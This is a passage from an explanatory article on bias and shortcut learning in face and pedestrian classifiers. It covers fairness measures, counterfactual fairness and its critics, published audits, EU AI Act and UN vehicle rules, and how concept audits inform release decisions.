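| Signs of age, group A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Signs of age, group B | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35% | 40% | 10% |

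The first classifier relies entirely on a shortcut but has equal selection rates. Its error rates are twice as high in group B because glasses are a poorer guide to age there. If both groups wore glasses in the same pattern, its selection rates and error rates would both be equal across groups, even though it would still rely only on glasses.

The second classifier violates both measures even though it has no shortcut, so a search for shortcuts would find nothing. Perhaps people in group B have darker skin and the till's camera underexposes their faces, which makes the signs of age harder to see. In that case, a better camera would help.

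The two measures can also conflict. If 60% of the customers in group A and 40% of those in group B are adults, a classifier that identifies adults perfectly has equal error rates (all zero) but unequal selection rates. Nobody would want equal selection rates from an age check, though some people want them when a program selects job applicants.

Overall accuracy can hide unequal errors, as it did for make-up in Denton and colleagues' smile classifier. It also missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces labeled "male" but 5.0% of those on other faces. A camera that used this classifier to wait until everyone smiled would miss men's smiles more than twice as often as women's.

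### Counterfactual fairness

Equal rates compare different people. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person who belongs to another group. For a person with features *x* and group *a*, the classifier is counterfactually fair if, for every answer *y* and every other group *a'*,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

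*U* stands for everything about the person that doesn't depend on the group, and *A* ← *a'* means setting the group to *a'* and updating whatever the group affects. These updates are essential to the definition. Dash and colleagues give the example of a chest-scan classifier. Age changes the relative sizes of a person's organs, so a realistic test of the effect of age has to change those sizes too.

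The result therefore depends on the causal graph someone assumes. In the till example, suppose that belonging to group B doesn't affect whether a person wears glasses, and that the different pattern comes from which customers happen to visit the shop. The glasses classifier is then counterfactually fair, despite its unequal errors. If the group does affect who wears glasses, the same classifier is unfair. Observing more customers may not show which graph is right. Dash and colleagues note that two causal models can make the same predictions about all observations, and even about the average results of all interventions, but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular person.

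This use of "counterfactual" also differs from its use in methods such as STEEX and OCTET, whose edits need not correspond to anything that could really have happened.

### Whether anyone can switch race or gender in an image

Some critics reject the comparison itself. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argued in 2019 that causal tests of racial discrimination misunderstand what race is. A causal graph shows race as one item, with arrows to others such as hairstyle, neighbourhood and income. This treats race as separate from those things, so that one could change it and work out the effects. The critics see race as a social category partly made up of such things, including how other people treat those they place in it. On this view, lightening a face produces a picture of a person with lighter skin, not of the same person as a member of another race.

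Defenders of causal tests can point to experiments that exposed real discrimination by sending employers identical job applications under different names. A critic can accept those results and still say that the researchers changed a signal of race, not race itself. This disagreement about what the experiments measured matters most when someone wants to conclude that a system treats a whole group fairly.

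Denton and colleagues largely accept the objection. They describe their edits as changes to observable characteristics of a face, such as a beard. A beard may correlate strongly with gender, but it neither constitutes gender nor is determined by it. On this reading, a test measures how sensitive a classifier is to appearance and doesn't show what would happen if the person belonged to another group.

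That makes the tests meaningful, but a group's members may differ from other people in many features at once, and a classifier that hardly reacts to any one of them may still react to the combination. To show that sensitivity to beards is unfair, someone also has to decide that beards should be irrelevant, find out who has them, and establish what happens to people the classifier gets wrong. The edits also can't reveal harm that comes from outside the face, such as a camera that underexposes dark skin.

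Denton and colleagues therefore present their tests as a complement to measuring error rates on real photographs of different groups. Error rates show which groups a classifier gets wrong more often, and edited images can help explain why. They can also show combinations of features that are too rare in a test set to give a reliable error rate.

### What audits of deployed face systems found

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for a 2019 paper, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rates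 for darker-skinned women had fallen to between 1.5% and 17.0%.

*Gender Shades* measured a gap but did not identify its cause. Later in 2018, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the cause, using methods similar to those for finding shortcuts. They changed the skin colour in photographs and found that gender classification remained stable, so skin colour was apparently not the main cause. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. Their explanations of the network's decisions pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and suggested that make-up on the lips and eyes counted as strong evidence for "female".

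If that is right, the programs may have worked less well for darker-skinned women partly because of a make-up shortcut. This would fit the prominence of the lips in gender classifiers trained on CelebA. But the evidence for make-up is weaker than the evidence against skin colour, because it comes from explanations and not from comparing the same women with and without make-up. Most of the researchers also worked for IBM, one of the companies in the original audit.

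The largest official measurements are of face recognition, which compares two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. For many algorithms, the rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but some algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training data matter, though NIST did not investigate the causes.

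In December 2025, the UK Home Office published similar results from the National Physical Laboratory's test of a program that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men, a difference that skin colour alone can hardly explain. Again, the test did not establish whether the program used hairstyle, make-up or any other feature.

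When police use face recognition, a false match is more serious than a wrong label in a photo album, because they may question the wrong person. Raising the score required for a match reduces false matches but causes police to miss more of the people they are looking for, so the choice of threshold also affects who is harmed.

### Pedestrians whom a detector misses

Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) that standard object detectors were less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones, by roughly five percentage points on average. They had people sort pedestrians in BDD100K images into the two groups. Neither time of day nor occlusion explained the gap. Giving more weight to some pedestrians during training reduced it.

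The study did not show that the detector used a shortcut. A detector might rely on contrast between a person and the street, which is legitimate evidence but works less well for some combinations of skin, clothing and background. It might have seen too few darker-skinned pedestrians, who were a minority in the data. Or it might have learned to use something that accompanies lighter-skinned pedestrians in these videos, which would be a shortcut. Changing only a pedestrian's skin tone in the same scene would help to distinguish reliance on contrast from a shortcut. Clothing may matter more than skin tone, because many pedestrians in street images show so little skin.

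Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on large collections of street images. An early version of their study, from 2023, reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, emphasises age instead. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and their performance differed significantly by gender at night. The evidence on skin tone is also thinner, because only 3,513 pedestrians had skin-tone labels, compared with 20,115 who had age labels.

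The gap for children is the more worrying result, but it doesn't prove that the detectors rely on a shortcut either. Children are smaller and fill fewer pixels, which would make them harder to detect even without a spurious correlation. The danger to a child is the same whatever the cause, but engineers need to know the cause because removing a shortcut won't help if the camera isn't sharp enough. These studies also tested detectors alone, not complete vehicle systems with lidar, radar or several frames of video.

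### The law on biased training data

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that deals directly with bias in training data. Article 10, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain biometric systems. It requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It also covers how they label the data and what they assume the data measure, and this last duty would be hard to satisfy with a label such as "attractive".

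These duties do not apply yet. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including biometrics. For AI in products that already fall under certain safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

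Providers also have little official guidance on how to test for bias. A system that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for AI was ready by then. It covers how providers manage quality in their organisations.

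The new Article 4a already matters for audits. To measure error rates by ethnic origin, a company needs to know people's ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The article allows companies to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It covers providers and deployers of high-risk and other AI systems, but it doesn't require companies to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

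Three of its conditions affect the methods for finding shortcuts:

- The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Edited faces are synthetic, so a company that could find the bias with them would have no grounds for using the real data. The side effects of edits are a good argument that they are often not enough.
- Other parties may not have access to the sensitive data, which makes it difficult to hand them to an independent auditor.
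- The company has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends. But a retrained network can adopt a substitute shortcut, so the company may need similar data again for the next version.

### The law on automated driving

Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars. The Act puts motor vehicles in a group of products to which only a few of its articles apply, and Article 10 isn't one of them. Corresponding requirements will reach ordinary vehicles only through changes to vehicle law, which the European Union expects "in due course". ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary by a transport partnership, is therefore misleading for ordinary vehicles when it lists vehicle safety components among the systems with high-risk duties from August 2028.

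Vehicle law concentrates on safety. The European Union already has technical specifications for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and approval authorities or their technical services must assess each system against them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation, No. 185, covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

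Under the rules summarised in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulations) and continuous monitoring after release. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but they may not apply everywhere, because a country can object to such a regulation or postpone applying it (United Nations, 2026).

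This summary doesn't mention bias or groups of pedestrians. A system that missed children much more often than adults could still fail the general test, since a competent driver sees children. But according to a meeting record at GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation relies less on fixed pass-fail tests than on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Whether anyone examines detection rates for children separately may therefore depend on the manufacturer's argument and the authority's questions.

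The US federal road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency will accept comments until 31 July 2027.

### Using an audit in a release decision

A concept-level audit can give the people who decide on a release a list of named features, with an estimate of how much each affects the model's output. They can then work out the consequences. Suppose the shop's audit identifies glasses, and the developers measure errors separately for adults with and without them. The classifier wrongly rejects 5% of the adults with glasses and 25% of those without. If 1,200 adults without glasses use the tills every day, 300 of them have to wait, which is 240 more than if their error rate were also 5%. The shop can compare this figure with the cost of retraining. The causal concept effect alone would not have produced the figure, because editing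 a concept can correct a wrong answer as well as cause one.

An audit can also show what else to test. Engineers who found the left-lane shortcut would collect scenes with an occupied left lane and a free right turn, and watch for such scenes after release. Both the scenes and the monitoring could go into a safety case.

No audit can prove that a model has no shortcuts, and even for the concepts it tests, a finding of no effect has a margin of error. If adding or removing glasses changes none of the model's answers on 200 faces, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a chain of shops with 100,000 customers a day, glasses could then affect up to 1,500 answers a day. This calculation assumes that the edits worked and that the 200 faces are representative of the customers.

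An audit for shortcuts also can't certify that a classifier is fair. In the invented example, the classifier that used only signs of age had unequal errors without a shortcut. And some systems shouldn't be released even if their errors are equal. Denton and colleagues count face recognition and gender classification among the tasks with great potential for abuse, because the highest risks often fall on people who are already marginalised. More accurate face recognition, for example, could make surveillance of protesters more effective.

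How much an outsider can find out depends on access:

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to new images | Compare pairs of edited or real photographs, cover concepts, and run searches such as TIME | Finding unsuspected shortcuts with small, precise edits |
| The model's weights as well | Run searches that need gradients, such as OCTET and ACE, and examine concepts inside the network | Tracing a shortcut to the training data |
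| The training data as well | Count the groups, check the labels and retrain without the correlation | Knowing how the people or scenes in actual use will differ |

The kind of audit in the first row requires neither weights nor training data, so journalists, academics, customers and campaign groups can do it, as *Gender Shades* showed. Testing 20 concepts on 200 photographs takes only 4,200 queries, one for each original and one for each edited version. The auditor still needs suitable photographs and permission to send them, and a company can limit the number of queries or change the model during the audit.

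In the EU, public bodies that enforce equality law will also be able to obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, under the amended Article 77. These documents can show what a provider tested, but a body still needs the model's outputs to check for a shortcut that nobody looked for.

Driving models are much harder for outsiders to audit. Anyone with an account may be able to use a face classifier online, but the public can't normally feed edited street scenes to a production car. Independent researchers can stage scenes on a test track, which is slow and expensive, or study planners whose weights are public, as CADET does with SparseDrive. Results from public planners may not apply to the models in cars on the road, so auditing those models usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation or an authority that can demand it.
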